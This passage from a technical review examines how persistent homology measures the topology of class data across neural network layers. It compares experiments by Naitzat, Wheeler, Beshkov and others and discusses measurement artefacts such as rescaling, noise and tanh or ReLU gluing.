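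**Rescaling.** Wheeler and colleagues divide all distances in a layer by the largest one, and Shaw and colleagues do the same for MNIST. They argue that this removes the effect of weight magnitudes, making Betti numbers comparable across layers. Rescaling does remove a uniform stretch, but not the effect of squeezing a square into a rectangle. After rescaling, the loop of the unit square lasts 0.293 and the loop of the rectangle 0.019. A single outlier can also change the largest distance, and with it the length of every bar in the layer.

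Shaw and colleagues computed barcodes for one class at a time, because pooling two classes mixes the shape of each with the gap between them. For example, in a dense sample of only the ring from earlier sections, the hole lasts until ε ≈ 1.15. If the sample also includes the disc, edges cross the gap and the hole fills at ε ≈ 0.33. Pooling two well-separated classes without holes gives β0 = 2, which describes their separation and not the shape of either.

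Sampling too few points delays the birth of a feature and so shortens its bar. *Robust Model Reconstruction Based on the Topological Understanding of Point Clouds* (2025) shows an undersampled sphere whose void the method missed. The number of points needed also grows quickly with intrinsic dimension, since spacing points a tenth of a manifold's width apart takes roughly 10 to the power d points in d dimensions. MNIST has about 7,000 images of each digit, fewer than the roughly 10,000 this spacing requires in four dimensions, and the estimates of intrinsic dimension quoted earlier for the digit 1 start at about 8. According to *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026), the topology inferred from sparse data may reflect the sample more than the system behind it.

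Naitzat and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce MNIST images from 784 dimensions to 50 before training and measuring. *Topological Steering* (2026) uses it to reduce activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B from 4,096 dimensions to 32. The stated reason in both cases is to save computation. But the Vietoris–Rips complex needs only pairwise distances, so the amount of computation depends far more on the number of points than on the number of coordinates. The reduction can also destroy topology. The first principal component of the squeezed square carries 96% of the variance, but projecting onto it turns the rectangle into a line segment, which has no loop.

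### Bars that measure curvature and convexity

Even with a perfect sample, not every bar would represent a topological feature. In *Persistent homology detects curvature*, Bubenik, Hull and colleagues (2019) studied discs of radius 1 cut from surfaces of constant curvature K between −2 and 2. The disc is flat when K = 0, a cap of a sphere when K is positive, and a piece of a saddle-like surface when K is negative. All these discs are homeomorphic, with Betti numbers 1, 0, 0, so homology cannot distinguish them.

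Barcodes can be used to estimate the curvature of the surface from which points were sampled. Bubenik and colleagues first studied balls growing around three points at equal distances from one another. The balls surround a small hole before they cover it, and the team proved that the hole's lifetime increases steadily with curvature. On a sphere, for example, the hole lasts longer than on a flat surface because the centre of the triangle is farther from its corners. They then sampled 1,000 points at a time from discs of known curvature, computed average persistence landscapes from the barcodes and trained a regression model on them. The model estimated the curvature of new discs with a typical error of 0.017. When they replaced each distance with its rank from shortest to longest, the error rose to 0.171, still small compared with the range of curvatures, which was 4.

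Most of these bars are short, and researchers often dismiss short bars as noise. Turkeš, Montúfar and Otter (2022) repeated the curvature experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Persistent Homology* and found that predictions got worse when they kept only the ten longest bars. A landscape norm or total bar length can therefore change between layers because a class manifold bends more or less, even if its Betti numbers stay the same.

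Turkeš and colleagues also proved that persistent homology can detect convexity. Their method takes the part of a shape within distance r of a chosen line, rather than a Vietoris–Rips complex, and records its connected pieces as r grows. The shape is convex exactly when every line gives only one bar. For the upper half-moon from earlier and the line through its two tips, the tips are separate pieces at r = 0 and join only at r = 1, when the top of the arc is included. This gives a second bar of length 1 even though the half-moon is a single piece, so long bars can also reflect geometry.

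The method can still be useful for counting holes. In another experiment by Turkeš and colleagues, it classified shapes in two and three dimensions by their number of holes more accurately than neural networks did, even with added noise.

### Noise in high dimensions

The method is much less reliable when the data has many more than three dimensions, as activations usually do. Damrich and colleagues placed 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1 in 50-dimensional space and added random noise to every coordinate. They scored each method by how far the longest loop bar stood out from the second longest. With straight-line distance, the score fell to zero once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.2.

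Noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates adds, on average, 2dσ² to the squared distance between two points. For d = 50 and σ = 0.2 this is 4, the square of the circle's diameter. Two points that started at the same place end up about 2 apart, and two from opposite sides about √(4 + 4) ≈ 2.8 apart. The loop is therefore born late and dies soon after, and it cannot be distinguished from accidental loops. In two dimensions, the same noise would leave points that started at the same place only about 0.4 apart.

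Counting steps along a nearest-neighbour graph gave only a modest improvement, probably because a single stray link across the circle creates a shortcut. Damrich and colleagues did better with distances based on random walks along the graph. One of them, *effective resistance*, depends on the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from one point to another and back. Few walks use a stray link, so the link changes this distance little. These distances also detected known cycles best in six datasets of gene activity in single cells. However, they need dense samples, and there is no proof that they solve the problem in general.

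Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* that the failure is general. If the number of points stays fixed while the number of noisy dimensions grows, the barcode of the noisy data does not converge to the true one. For connected pieces, the error grows like the square root of the dimension. A normalised form of principal component analysis keeps the error bounded, which is a better reason for reducing dimensions than saving computation. But this method requires knowing how many dimensions the noiseless data occupy, which Damrich and colleagues consider unrealistic.

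Noise can distort comparisons between layers because its effect on distances depends on layer width. With equal noise per neuron or pixel, the noise distance in a layer of 10 neurons is about nine times smaller than in an input of 784 pixels. A loop hidden by noise at the input could therefore appear in a later layer, and many accidental loops could vanish, without any change in the class manifold. The amount of noise in real activations, and how it changes with depth, will differ from network to network.

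### What a careful measurement would report

A careful study would report, for each class and each layer, a barcode or the Betti numbers over a wide range of scales. It would state the distance, the value of k, the rescaling rule and any dimensionality reduction, and whether the researchers fixed these choices before looking at the later layers. It would also repeat the calculation with another kind of distance, and with and without rescaling. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026), which computed barcodes from a network's weights, found that raw and normalised results disagreed.

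Repeated samples and training runs would show how much of a difference in the counts is due to chance. Samples of increasing size would show whether the counts have settled. If the number of loops still changes when the sample doubles, it depends on the sample size and can't yet be taken as a property of the class.

The study would also need a control for the squeezed square, such as an invertible linear map that gives the input points the same spread along their principal components as the layer does. Any fall in the measured Betti numbers under this map comes from geometry alone. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* lists the lack of a matched-geometry control among its limitations.

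Another option is to run the method on a trained network that cannot map different points to the same point, such as the i-RevNet described earlier. Its true Betti numbers are the same at every layer before the final step, so any decline the method finds in those layers is measurement error. A decline in an ordinary network of similar size and accuracy is evidence of simpler topology only if it is clearly larger than this error.

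## Experiments in which topology becomes simpler with depth

The main evidence that trained networks simplify the topology of their classes comes from *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*. Naitzat and colleagues trained small networks on data whose Betti numbers they knew, estimated them again after every layer, and found that these numbers nearly always fell to 1, 0, 0. Later studies report similar declines in other quantities in much larger image classifiers.

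### Three datasets with known topology

Each of the three datasets has two classes, a and b, which do not touch. In the first, class a consists of nine discs, and class b is a larger disc with nine holes, one around each small disc. The second consists of nine pairs of linked solid rings (solid tori) in three dimensions, with one ring of each pair in each class. The third has nine units, also in three dimensions. In each unit, a thick spherical shell of class b encloses a shell of class a, which encloses a ball of class b.

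| Dataset | β0, β1, β2 of class a | β0, β1, β2 of class b | Points for training | Points for Betti numbers | Neighbours k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discs | 9, 0, 0 | 1, 9, 0 | 7,800 | 2,600 | 14 |
| Linked tori | 9, 9, 0 | 9, 9, 0 | 45,000 | 11,250 | 35 |
| Nested spheres | 9, 0, 9 | 18, 0, 9 | 37,800 | 9,450 | 35 |

The standard network had nine layers of 15 neurons followed by an output layer of two. Naitzat and colleagues varied the activation (ReLU, leaky ReLU or tanh), width and depth (four to ten layers). For each of the 41 combinations of dataset and design, they collected at least 30 networks that classified every training point correctly and misclassified about 0.01% of new points.

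They measured distances by counting links in the nearest-neighbour graph from the previous section. They chose k so that the input points of a class formed the correct number of pieces, and then chose a scale at which the loops and voids were also correct. If several settings worked, they took one near the middle of the range. The scale was 2.5 for all three datasets. Since distances in the graph are whole numbers, this joins any two points at most two links apart. The choice of settings mattered a great deal. For the linked tori, some other settings gave as many as 1,586 loops instead of nine.

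They then kept k and the scale fixed for every layer of every network. This saved a lot of computation, because finding the settings took more than 80 minutes, while computing a Betti number at a single known scale took between a few tens of seconds and half an hour. However, they had checked the settings against a known answer only at the input.

### How fast the Betti numbers fell

The estimated Betti numbers of class a fell with depth in all three datasets, and networks of the same design gave similar curves. The Betti numbers fell fastest in ReLU networks, more slowly with leaky ReLU and slowest with tanh. The tanh networks also varied most between training runs, and in some of them the number of pieces rose from one layer to the next.

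The loops of the linked tori lasted longer than any other feature, especially with tanh. Layers with 15 neurons have twelve more dimensions than these data, so the networks could separate the rings without removing any loops. Naitzat and colleagues tracked Betti numbers but not how linearly separable the classes were at each layer, so their results don't show whether the classes became separable before or after the loops vanished.

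The experiments on width mainly used the discs, with leaky ReLU. A single three-neuron layer in the middle of a wider network caused a large drop in the Betti numbers, and narrow networks simplified the data faster than networks with 50 neurons per layer. However, according to the paper's list of designs, the narrow networks, which had five neurons per layer, also had a three-neuron layer in the middle, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of narrow layers in general from that of one very narrow layer. For the tori and the spheres, making the layers wider than 15 neurons made almost no difference.

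Networks with fewer layers were harder to train to near-perfect accuracy. In the ones that reached it, the early layers still changed the Betti numbers only slightly, and the last layers made larger reductions. Naitzat and colleagues concluded that complicated data need deep networks because simplifying them takes many steps.

### Handwritten digits

They had no known Betti numbers to match for the real data. They reduced the MNIST images to 50 dimensions and trained networks to tell one digit from the other nine. The networks had ten neurons in each layer before the two-neuron output. They then computed the topological complexity of the chosen digit at three scales, which correspond to one, two and three links in the graph. The table gives their results for the digit 0 at the two smaller scales, 1.5 and 2.5.

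| Layer | ReLU, 1.5 | Leaky ReLU, 1.5 | tanh, 1.5 | ReLU, 2.5 | Leaky ReLU, 2.5 | tanh, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 525 | 525 | 525 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 199 | 340 | 408 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 106 | 182 | 356 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 27 | 108 | 266 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 13 | 38 | 233 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 145 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 156 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | 88 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
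| 8 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

At scale 1.5, the complexity falls from 525 to 1 by layer 6 with ReLU and by layer 8 with leaky ReLU. With tanh, it falls to 9 by the output. Naitzat and colleagues called this an "unmistakable reduction in topological complexity" and took it to confirm their results on synthetic data.

The other two scales give much weaker support. At 3.5, the zeros are a single piece without holes in the input, so there is nothing to simplify. Their complexity stays at 1 in every layer, except that the tanh network raises it to 3 at the output. At 2.5, the complexity starts at only 6. With tanh, it drops to 1, climbs to 14 in layer 5, and drops to 1 again before ending at 4. Even with ReLU, it falls to 2 and rises back to 6 before ending at 1.

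No scale is known to reflect the true shape of the class, but 1.5 looks the least plausible. The Betti numbers came from a third of the 10,000 test images, which would contain about 330 zeros if the digits appeared in their usual proportions. A complexity of 525 would then mean more pieces, loops and voids combined than points. Most of these are probably gaps in the graph. In high-dimensional data, two neighbours of a point are often not neighbours of each other, which leaves many small cycles unfilled. If the layers squeeze the class into fewer directions, neighbourhoods overlap more and the cycles fill in, so the count would fall even if the class never had any holes.

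Naitzat and colleagues repeated the experiment on radio signals from pulsars and other sources, on statistics from images of genuine and forged banknotes, and on electrical measurements from faulty motors. They computed barcodes at every layer and again found simpler topology in later layers, with ReLU simplifying it more than tanh. On the banknotes, loops and voids disappeared with both activations, but ReLU left one piece and tanh left two. These samples were also small, with only 240 entries in the banknote test set, half of them genuine.

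### Early layers or late ones

Accounts of these experiments differ on where in the network the simplification happens, which matters for explaining the role of depth. Naitzat and colleagues conclude that the first layers mostly change geometry and that topology changes mainly in later layers. The 2023 survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* repeats this conclusion. Beshkov instead describes the same experiments as showing that the initial layers rapidly reduce the Betti numbers in all three synthetic datasets. Beshkov reran the experiments with ReLU networks, using the same method on smaller samples, and again found a rapid early decline.

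The MNIST results are consistent with Beshkov's description. At scale 1.5, the first layer of the ReLU network accounts for 62% of the total fall in complexity, and the first three layers for 95%. The first three layers account for 80% of the fall with leaky ReLU and 50% with tanh.

The claim about late layers fits some other networks better. One ReLU network with only three neurons per layer learned to recognise five discs inside a square. The discs formed five separate pieces after layer 2, four after layers 3 to 5, two after layer 6 and one after layer 7. The shallow networks also made most of their reductions late. But in ten-layer ReLU networks with more neurons than they needed, the measured topology became simpler in the early layers, so these networks offer little evidence that the extra layers are needed to simplify it.

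### Why tanh networks seem to lose topology

Most of the declines in Betti numbers with tanh and leaky ReLU are impossible in exact arithmetic. As an earlier section showed, a layer with either activation maps distinct points to the same point only if its weight matrix does. In the standard networks, the output layer's matrix does this because it narrows from 15 neurons to two, but training is very unlikely to make any other matrix lose rank exactly. The true Betti numbers of both classes should therefore stay constant through the first nine layers.

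Naitzat and colleagues noticed this problem for tanh and attributed the decline to rounding, which makes tanh(10) and tanh(11) equal in 32-bit arithmetic. In double precision, tanh(x) rounds to exactly 1 from about x = 19, and in the 16-bit format they consider, from about x = 3.5. They suspected that rounding might also explain why networks sometimes work surprisingly well in low precision.

Rounding is unlikely to explain most of the measured decline, although it can glue points together. A layer sends two points to the same output only if rounding removes their difference in every neuron. The rounding explanation is even harder to apply to leaky ReLU, which never levels off and so has no large inputs that all round to the same value. Yet the Betti numbers fell faster with leaky ReLU than with tanh. In the MNIST experiment, the leaky ReLU network's complexity dropped from 340 after layer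 1 to 1 after layer 8, and all the layers in between had ten neurons.

In some tanh networks, the number of pieces of the nine-disc class also increased. No continuous function can break a connected piece in two, so these increases are most likely estimation errors. If the method can overcount pieces, it can presumably undercount them too.

An alternative explanation is uneven shrinking, as with the squeezed square in the previous section. Counting links does not fully protect against it, because the graph changes when the gaps between pieces shrink more than the spacing within them. For example, 31 points spaced 0.1 apart from 0 to 3 and another 21 spaced 0.1 apart from 5 to 7 give a graph with two pieces when k = 14, because every point has its 14 nearest neighbours within 1.4 and the gap is 2 wide. After one tanh, the gap is only 0.005 wide. The 14 nearest neighbours of the point that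 started at 3 now include 11 from the other group, so the graph has a single piece. All 52 points still have different values, even in 32-bit arithmetic.

Leaky ReLU can have a similar effect, since it shrinks gaps between negative numbers fivefold and leaves gaps between positive numbers unchanged. These effects can build up over several layers.

Running the same networks in higher precision would help decide between the two explanations. If rounding caused the decline, the Betti numbers should fall more slowly at higher precision, whereas if uneven shrinking caused it, the curves should stay nearly the same. None of the experiments that Naitzat and colleagues list varied the precision.

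The ReLU results are harder to interpret for the same reason. A ReLU network can glue points in any layer, so part of its measured decline may be real. But the leaky ReLU networks serve as the control proposed in the previous section, since they are trained and accurate but their hidden layers cannot glue points. The method shows a steep decline in them too, so only the difference between the ReLU and leaky ReLU curves is evidence of gluing, and that difference could also arise because ReLU squeezes the data more.

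### Larger image classifiers

Magai and Ayzenberg (2022), in *Topology and geometry of data manifold in deep learning*, criticised the reliance on a single scale and used the whole barcode instead. They trained four types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, each with ten blocks of layers of width 128, and repeatedly fed in 300 training images from one class at a time. After each block, they added up the lengths of the bars for connected pieces and, separately, for loops.

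Both sums fell with depth, and they fell further as training progressed. The decline began in the first blocks of a ResNet, but about halfway through MobileNetV2 and SE-ResNet, which also have skip connections. Across 50 ResNets with different training settings, the sum for connected pieces in the last layer correlated at −0.9 with accuracy on test images, so networks with shorter bars tended to be more accurate.

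These sums are not Betti numbers, however. The bars for connected pieces add up to the length of the shortest tree of straight segments joining all the points, so their sum shrinks as the class contracts, even if its topology stays the same. The result is good evidence that the network moves the points of each class closer together, which supports collapse more than simpler topology.

The decline doesn't occur in every type of image classifier either. Magai (2023), in *Deep neural networks architectures from the perspective of manifold learning*, applied the same measures to Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with attention. The transformers' bar sums hardly changed from block to block. Among 16 Vision Transformers, a smaller sum in the last layer was still associated with higher test accuracy (correlation −0.87), so this link does not depend on a steady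 decline with depth.

Suresh, Abrol and colleagues (2023), in *On Characterizing the Evolution of Embedding Space of Neural Networks*, studied nine networks trained on ImageNet, including several ResNets and DenseNets. They reported topological complexities in the thousands or tens of thousands that dropped steeply towards the last layers. But these numbers describe individual images, not classes. A convolutional layer turns an image into a three-dimensional array of activations (height, width and channels). They treated this array as a block of small cubes, selected cubes by comparing their values with a threshold, and counted the pieces, loops and voids that the selected cubes form. They averaged the totals over all the images.

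These totals could fall while a class manifold kept its shape, and they depend on the size of the array. In a ResNet-18, an image 224 pixels wide gives an array of about 200,000 values after the first group of blocks and about 25,000 after the last, which leaves much less room for holes. Suresh and colleagues also found that the number of channels directly affects the totals, that pooling layers cut them drastically, and that the decline is not always steady. The rate of decline still helped predict a network's accuracy after it was adapted to a new dataset, outperforming an established score in 10 of 14 comparisons.

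Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, tested how much barcodes vary between training runs. They trained 100 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For every layer, they took one strong activation from each of 1,000 test images and computed a barcode. They then measured the differences between layers' barcodes, both within one network and between two networks. The two sets of differences had an average correlation of about 0.91. The barcodes therefore seem to reflect the network's design and the data rather than chance variation in training. But a difference between two barcodes does not show which layer has the simpler topology.

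Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, examined the features just before the final linear layer of two ResNet-18s, one trained on MNIST and the other on CIFAR-10. They compared the barcodes of training and test images with those of unfamiliar images from EMNIST, which contains more kinds of handwritten characters, and CIFAR-100. Bars were longer on average for the unfamiliar images than for either training or test images. Datta and colleagues concluded that networks simplify the topology of familiar data, including unseen test images, but not of unfamiliar data. However, they measured only one layer, and average bar length depends on distances, so the same result would appear if the networks packed familiar images into tight clusters and scattered unfamiliar ones between them, whatever the Betti numbers of either group.

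## Experiments that dispute a steady loss of topology

In 2021, Wheeler and colleagues trained new networks on the same kind of nine-disc data that Naitzat and colleagues had used in their 2020 paper. Topological complexity did not fall steadily from layer to layer, and it tended to rise during training. Wheeler and colleagues wrote that this contradicted the 2020 result, but the contradiction is smaller than it looks because the two groups used "topological complexity" for different quantities. Beshkov later raised a deeper objection, that the early fall in Betti numbers may come from how they were measured.

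### The nine discs with a different measure

Wheeler and colleagues placed 14,235 points on a square grid covering the nine discs and the class that surrounds them, and trained 100 networks on 90% of the points, each from different random starting weights. Every network had ten layers of 15 ReLU neurons and a linear output layer of two neurons, and reached 100% accuracy on the training points. Wheeler and colleagues saved each network at several stages between 50% and 100% accuracy, whereas Naitzat and colleagues measured only finished networks.

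They then fed in points from the surrounding class and computed a barcode for the loops at every layer, using rescaled straight-line distances. They measured a layer's complexity as the norm of its persistence landscape, averaged over the 100 networks. The nine holes were visible in the average landscapes of the early layers. According to *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, the norm rose over the first layers and fell over the last ones. This departure from a steady fall grew as the networks became more accurate.

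Wheeler and colleagues also tested whether the landscapes at different stages of training differed by more than chance, and found that every pair of stages did, with p-values of at most 0.016. But because this test compares whole sequences of landscapes, it shows that training changes them and does not show whether complexity rises or falls with depth.

### Why the two results differ

The 2020 curves for this dataset track the nine discs, whose only topological feature is that they are nine separate pieces. Wheeler and colleagues tracked the surrounding class and counted only loops. A network can bring the pieces of one class together without closing the holes in the other. For example, it could lift the discs out of the plane and slide them together above the surrounding sheet, which would still have nine holes. But the choice of class probably doesn't fully explain the different results,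 because Naitzat and colleagues report that the Betti numbers of both classes fell.

The choice of measure matters more, because the landscape norm and the number of holes can move in opposite directions. A Betti number counts holes, whereas the landscape norm depends mostly on the lengths of the longest bars. Suppose the surrounding class has nine holes at some layer, each with a bar of length 0.1. A bar of length L adds L³/12 to the squared norm, so the norm is √(9 × 0.1³/12) ≈ 0.027. If the next layer fills eight of the holes and stretches the ninth until its bar is 0.3 long, the norm rises to 0.047. If it instead keeps all nine holes but halves their bars, the norm falls to 0.010.

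The choice of distance measure also contributes to the difference between the studies. Stretching a hole does not affect the graph distance used in the 2020 study as long as each point keeps the same neighbours, but under straight-line distance a hole that widens relative to the rest of the class has a longer bar. This may also explain why complexity rose with training, since a network that becomes more accurate may push the discs further from the class around them and so widen the holes. Wheeler and colleagues published norms and average landscapes but no counts of loops at each layer, so their curves neither confirm nor rule out this explanation.

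In a later experiment on images of the digit 0, Shaw and colleagues rescaled each layer's distances as Wheeler and colleagues had, but counted pieces at a fixed scale. The number of pieces fell with depth. So the rescaling alone does not produce a rise, and the more likely causes are the norm and the choice to measure loops rather than pieces. The comparison is loose because the networks were of a different type. Nobody seems to have changed the class, the distance and the measure one at a time on the same trained networks. That test would settle the question with little effort.

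The two groups disagree less than the word "contradicting" suggests. Both measured low complexity at the end of the network in their experiments on the discs, and they dispute how it changes in the layers before that.

### Handwritten digits and local homology

Wheeler and colleagues also trained ten seven-layer ReLU networks on MNIST to nearly 100% accuracy. According to the same survey, complexity fell over the first layers and rose over the last ones. But Wheeler's team measured *local homology*, which describes the shape of the data around one point, here the origin of each layer's space.

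The calculation has three steps:

1. Rescale the layer so that the median distance of its points from the origin is 1.
2. Move every point further out than that onto the sphere of radius 1.
3. Set all distances between points on the sphere to zero, which in effect glues the sphere into a single point.

When data lie along k straight rays from the origin, the glued sphere joins the rays' outer ends, so any two rays form a loop. This gives k − 1 independent loops. Data without any holes can therefore have many loops in this measure.

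Wheeler and colleagues observed this arrangement. They used 2,000 images from all ten classes, and in the later layers the images of each digit gathered along a ray from the origin. Ten such rays would give nine loops, so one would expect complexity to rise towards the output in a network that separates its classes well. Each ray is a single piece without holes, with the Betti numbers 1, 0, 0 that Naitzat and colleagues reported for the end of their networks. The MNIST result concerns how the classes are arranged relative to one another, and it does not conflict with the claim that each class becomes simpler.

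### Simplification at different depths

The most recent rerun of the nine-disc experiment, by Shaw and colleagues in 2026, used *predictive coding networks*, in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below. For each input, the network adjusts the activity of its layers over many steps until the prediction errors are small. If the output is fixed to a class, the same process can find an input that fits that class. Such a network therefore has a use for details that an ordinary classifier could discard.

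They followed only the discs through eight hidden layers in 30 trained networks of each design, using the graph distance and fixed scale of the 2020 study. The measured number of pieces fell with depth in these networks too. To measure how deep in the network the loss occurred, they averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by the number of pieces lost there. By this measure, the predictive coding networks lost their pieces 3.6 layers later, on average, than ordinary networks of the same size and accuracy. The gap was in the same direction for every combination of widths and activation.

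The measure misses any increase in the number of pieces, because it replaces the count at each layer with the lowest count so far. If the counts from the input onwards are 9, 4, 7, 2 and 1, the calculation treats them as 9, 4, 4, 2 and 1, which removes the rise from four to seven. The average depth is 1.875 for both sequences. Results in this form cannot show whether the loss of topology is steady, because the calculation assumes that it never reverses.

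Shaw and colleagues also report that designs that lost their pieces later generated more realistic inputs, with a rank correlation of −0.58 between the depth of the loss and the reconstruction error. They interpret this as a trade-off between simplifying the data and being able to reconstruct them. Network size is a competing explanation, because larger networks lost their pieces later, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.79, and might reconstruct better for other reasons.

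### A surface with a twist

Shahidullah (2022), in *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations*, used a more complicated shape. The network had to distinguish points on a closed surface in four-dimensional space from uniform random noise. Shahidullah describes the surface as a torus with a twist like that of a Klein bottle, but the formula gives an actual Klein bottle, whose tube comes back flipped after one trip around the ring. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, a Klein bottle has the same Betti numbers as a hollow torus (1, 2 and 1), and the barcode of the raw data showed the expected one piece and two long loops.

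The network had hidden layers of 10, 30 and 10 neurons and reached about 98% accuracy with ReLU. Shahidullah repeated the experiment with tanh. At each layer, Shahidullah clustered the activations and computed barcodes for the clusters. The first two layers of both networks had loops like those of the original surface, but with much shorter bars. In the third layer of the ReLU network, the clusters were too noisy to yield any barcode. The features seemed to last longer with tanh.

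Shahidullah suggests that early layers come close to being homeomorphisms and that deeper layers change the topology, but says none of the study's results are conclusive. That caution is justified, because the study used two small networks and a clustering step decided which points entered the barcode. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the deeper layers change the topology. The surface has dimension 2, and almost every linear map into five or more dimensions is one-to-one on it. Since tanh is also one-to-one, all three hidden layers of the tanh network should preserve the surface's topology unless training made a weight matrix lose rank. The change that Shahidullah saw in that network's deeper layers was therefore probably geometric.

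### Two ways for a ReLU network to glue points

All these experiments infer topology from distances between activations. An alternative is to look for the gluing itself, using the network's weights.

The convex regions on which a ReLU network is affine correspond to patterns of active neurons. For any input, each neuron is either on, with a positive output, or off, with output 0, and the inputs that share one on-off pattern in all layers up to layer K form one region. The network's map on that region is

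Φ(x) = (Q_K W_K ⋯ Q₂W₂Q₁W₁)x + c.

Here W₁ to W_K are the weight matrices, and each Q is a diagonal matrix with 1 for every neuron that is on and 0 for every neuron that is off. The two ways of gluing that Beshkov identified differ in where the glued points lie:

- **Rank loss.** Both points lie in the same region, and the matrix product on that region has too low a rank to keep them apart.
- **Overlap.** The points lie in different regions, and the images of the two regions meet.

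A single ReLU layer can glue inputs together only by losing rank within a linear region. The positive coordinates of its output are the active neurons, so two inputs with the same output have the same activation pattern and lie in the same region. The images of different regions can therefore overlap only in a network with at least two layers.

The XOR problem shows both. One class consists of the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), the other of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and no line separates them. Beshkov gives two networks that solve it. The rank solution has a single layer of two neurons,

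ReLU(y − x − 0.5) and ReLU(x − y − 0.5).

Both neurons output zero wherever x and y differ by less than 0.5, so they map that whole strip of the plane, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), to the origin.

The overlap solution has four neurons in its first layer:

h₁ = ReLU(2x + y − 0.5), h₂ = ReLU(x + 2y − 0.5),

h₃ = ReLU(2.5 − 2x − y), h₄ = ReLU(2.5 − x − 2y).

The second layer computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂) and ReLU(h₃ − h₄). Only h₃ and h₄ are active at (0, 0), and only h₁ and h₂ are active at (1, 1), so the two points lie in different regions. At each point the two active neurons have equal values, which cancel in the second layer.

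| Input | Class | Rank solution | Overlap solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | B | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | B | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) |

In both solutions, the line where the two outputs add up to 0.25 separates the classes.

Gluing can make a shape more complex. Beshkov and Einevoll consider a region of rank 0 that crosses a circle in n separate arcs, with the network one-to-one everywhere else. The network sends all the arcs to one point, and the n pieces of circle between them become n loops that meet there, so β1 goes from 1 to n. Betti numbers could therefore rise from one layer to the next even if they were measured perfectly.

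### How much rank trained networks lose

Beshkov and Einevoll studied rank loss by itself. They first passed 1,000 random points through single random layers and recorded the lowest rank at any point. This minimum rose with the layer's width until it equalled the input dimension, mostly because wider layers are more likely to have enough neurons on. A layer can preserve ten-dimensional data near a point only if at least ten neurons are on there. Assuming for a rough estimate that every on-off pattern is equally likely, a layer of 20 neurons would have too few on in 41% of patterns, and a layer of 50 in about three patterns in a million.

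Training can undo this protection. A network with layers of 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 100 neurons, trained on MNIST, reached more than 98.4% accuracy on test images. Before training, the rank of the network's affine map around a test image was about half the width of the layer. After training, the average rank was close to 7, the low end of the 7 to 13 that Pope and colleagues estimated for the intrinsic dimension of MNIST. The rank fell much less around random noise images, so the network had learned to discard dimensions specifically around the digits.

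This may not have removed any holes. Where the rank is lower than the dimension of the data, the network must map some distinct points to the same point. But flattening a hole-free piece of a class often leaves the class's Betti numbers unchanged. The rank measurements show that trained layers reduce the data's dimension, which is closer to collapse than to simplifying its topology.

The effect of training also depended on the task. Beshkov and Einevoll trained networks to compute the sum of the squares of 20 inputs, rounded to a small number of levels. With two or three levels, which is much like classification, training reduced the number of neurons active at a typical input. As the number of levels grew and the target approached a continuous function, training increased that number. Classification therefore encourages a loss of rank, but this loss is not a general effect of training or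 depth.

### Counting holes after gluing

Beshkov's method for overlaps starts from the *quotient space* M/∼, which is the input manifold M with all points that the network sends to the same output at a given layer treated as a single point. This space is homeomorphic to the image of M at that layer. For example, if a network bends the interval from 0 to 1 into a closed curve and glues only its two ends, the quotient space is a circle. One can therefore find a layer's Betti numbers by knowing only the shape of the input and which of its points the network has glued together, without measuring any distances in that layer.

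To find glued points, Beshkov takes a data point p in one region and checks whether any point in another region has the same output. Within a region, the network is affine and the boundaries are flat, so the conditions on such a point are all linear equations and inequalities. Finding a point that satisfies them is a *linear program*, which standard software can solve quickly.

In the overlap solution to XOR, let p be (0, 0), whose output is (0, 0). The region that contains (1, 1) is the set of points where

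2x + y ≥ 2.5, x + 2y ≥ 2.5 and y ≥ x.

The network's output is (0, 0) everywhere in this region, so the program only has to find a point that satisfies the three inequalities. The point (1, 1) does, and the method records an overlap between the two regions.

The method repeats this for other points and pairs of regions, then groups the glued points, so that if a is glued to b and b to c, all three are in the same group. It sets the distance between members of a group to zero, recomputes all other distances as shortest routes through the data, and runs persistent homology on the input points. The method still requires a choice of scale, but only at the input, where the known topology of synthetic data can serve as a check.

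### The three synthetic datasets again

Beshkov applied both methods to the three datasets of the 2020 study (the discs, linked tori and nested shells). Finding the regions and overlaps was too slow for the original sample sizes, so Beshkov used 7,800, 7,500 and 8,000 points. For each dataset, Beshkov trained 30 ReLU networks with nine layers of 15 neurons to more than 99.9% accuracy, and removed the few misclassified points before measuring. The scale was again 2.5, and each point in the graph had 14 neighbours for the discs and 19 for the other two datasets.

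Persistent homology reproduced the rapid early decline, but quotient homology showed a slower decline for every feature in all three datasets. Beshkov concludes that the early layers twist and squeeze the classes so that they appear simpler under a distance-based method, while their actual topology changes more gradually.

The leaky ReLU networks of the previous section support the same conclusion, without any assumptions about overlaps or linear programs. Oddly, Naitzat and colleagues' written conclusion, that the initial layers mostly change geometry, also fits Beshkov's slower curves better than it fits their own measured curves.

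Topology is still lost in Beshkov's quotient calculation, but the Betti numbers fall later. This removes much of the support for the idea that a network starts simplifying the topology of its classes in the first layer.

### Nested spheres

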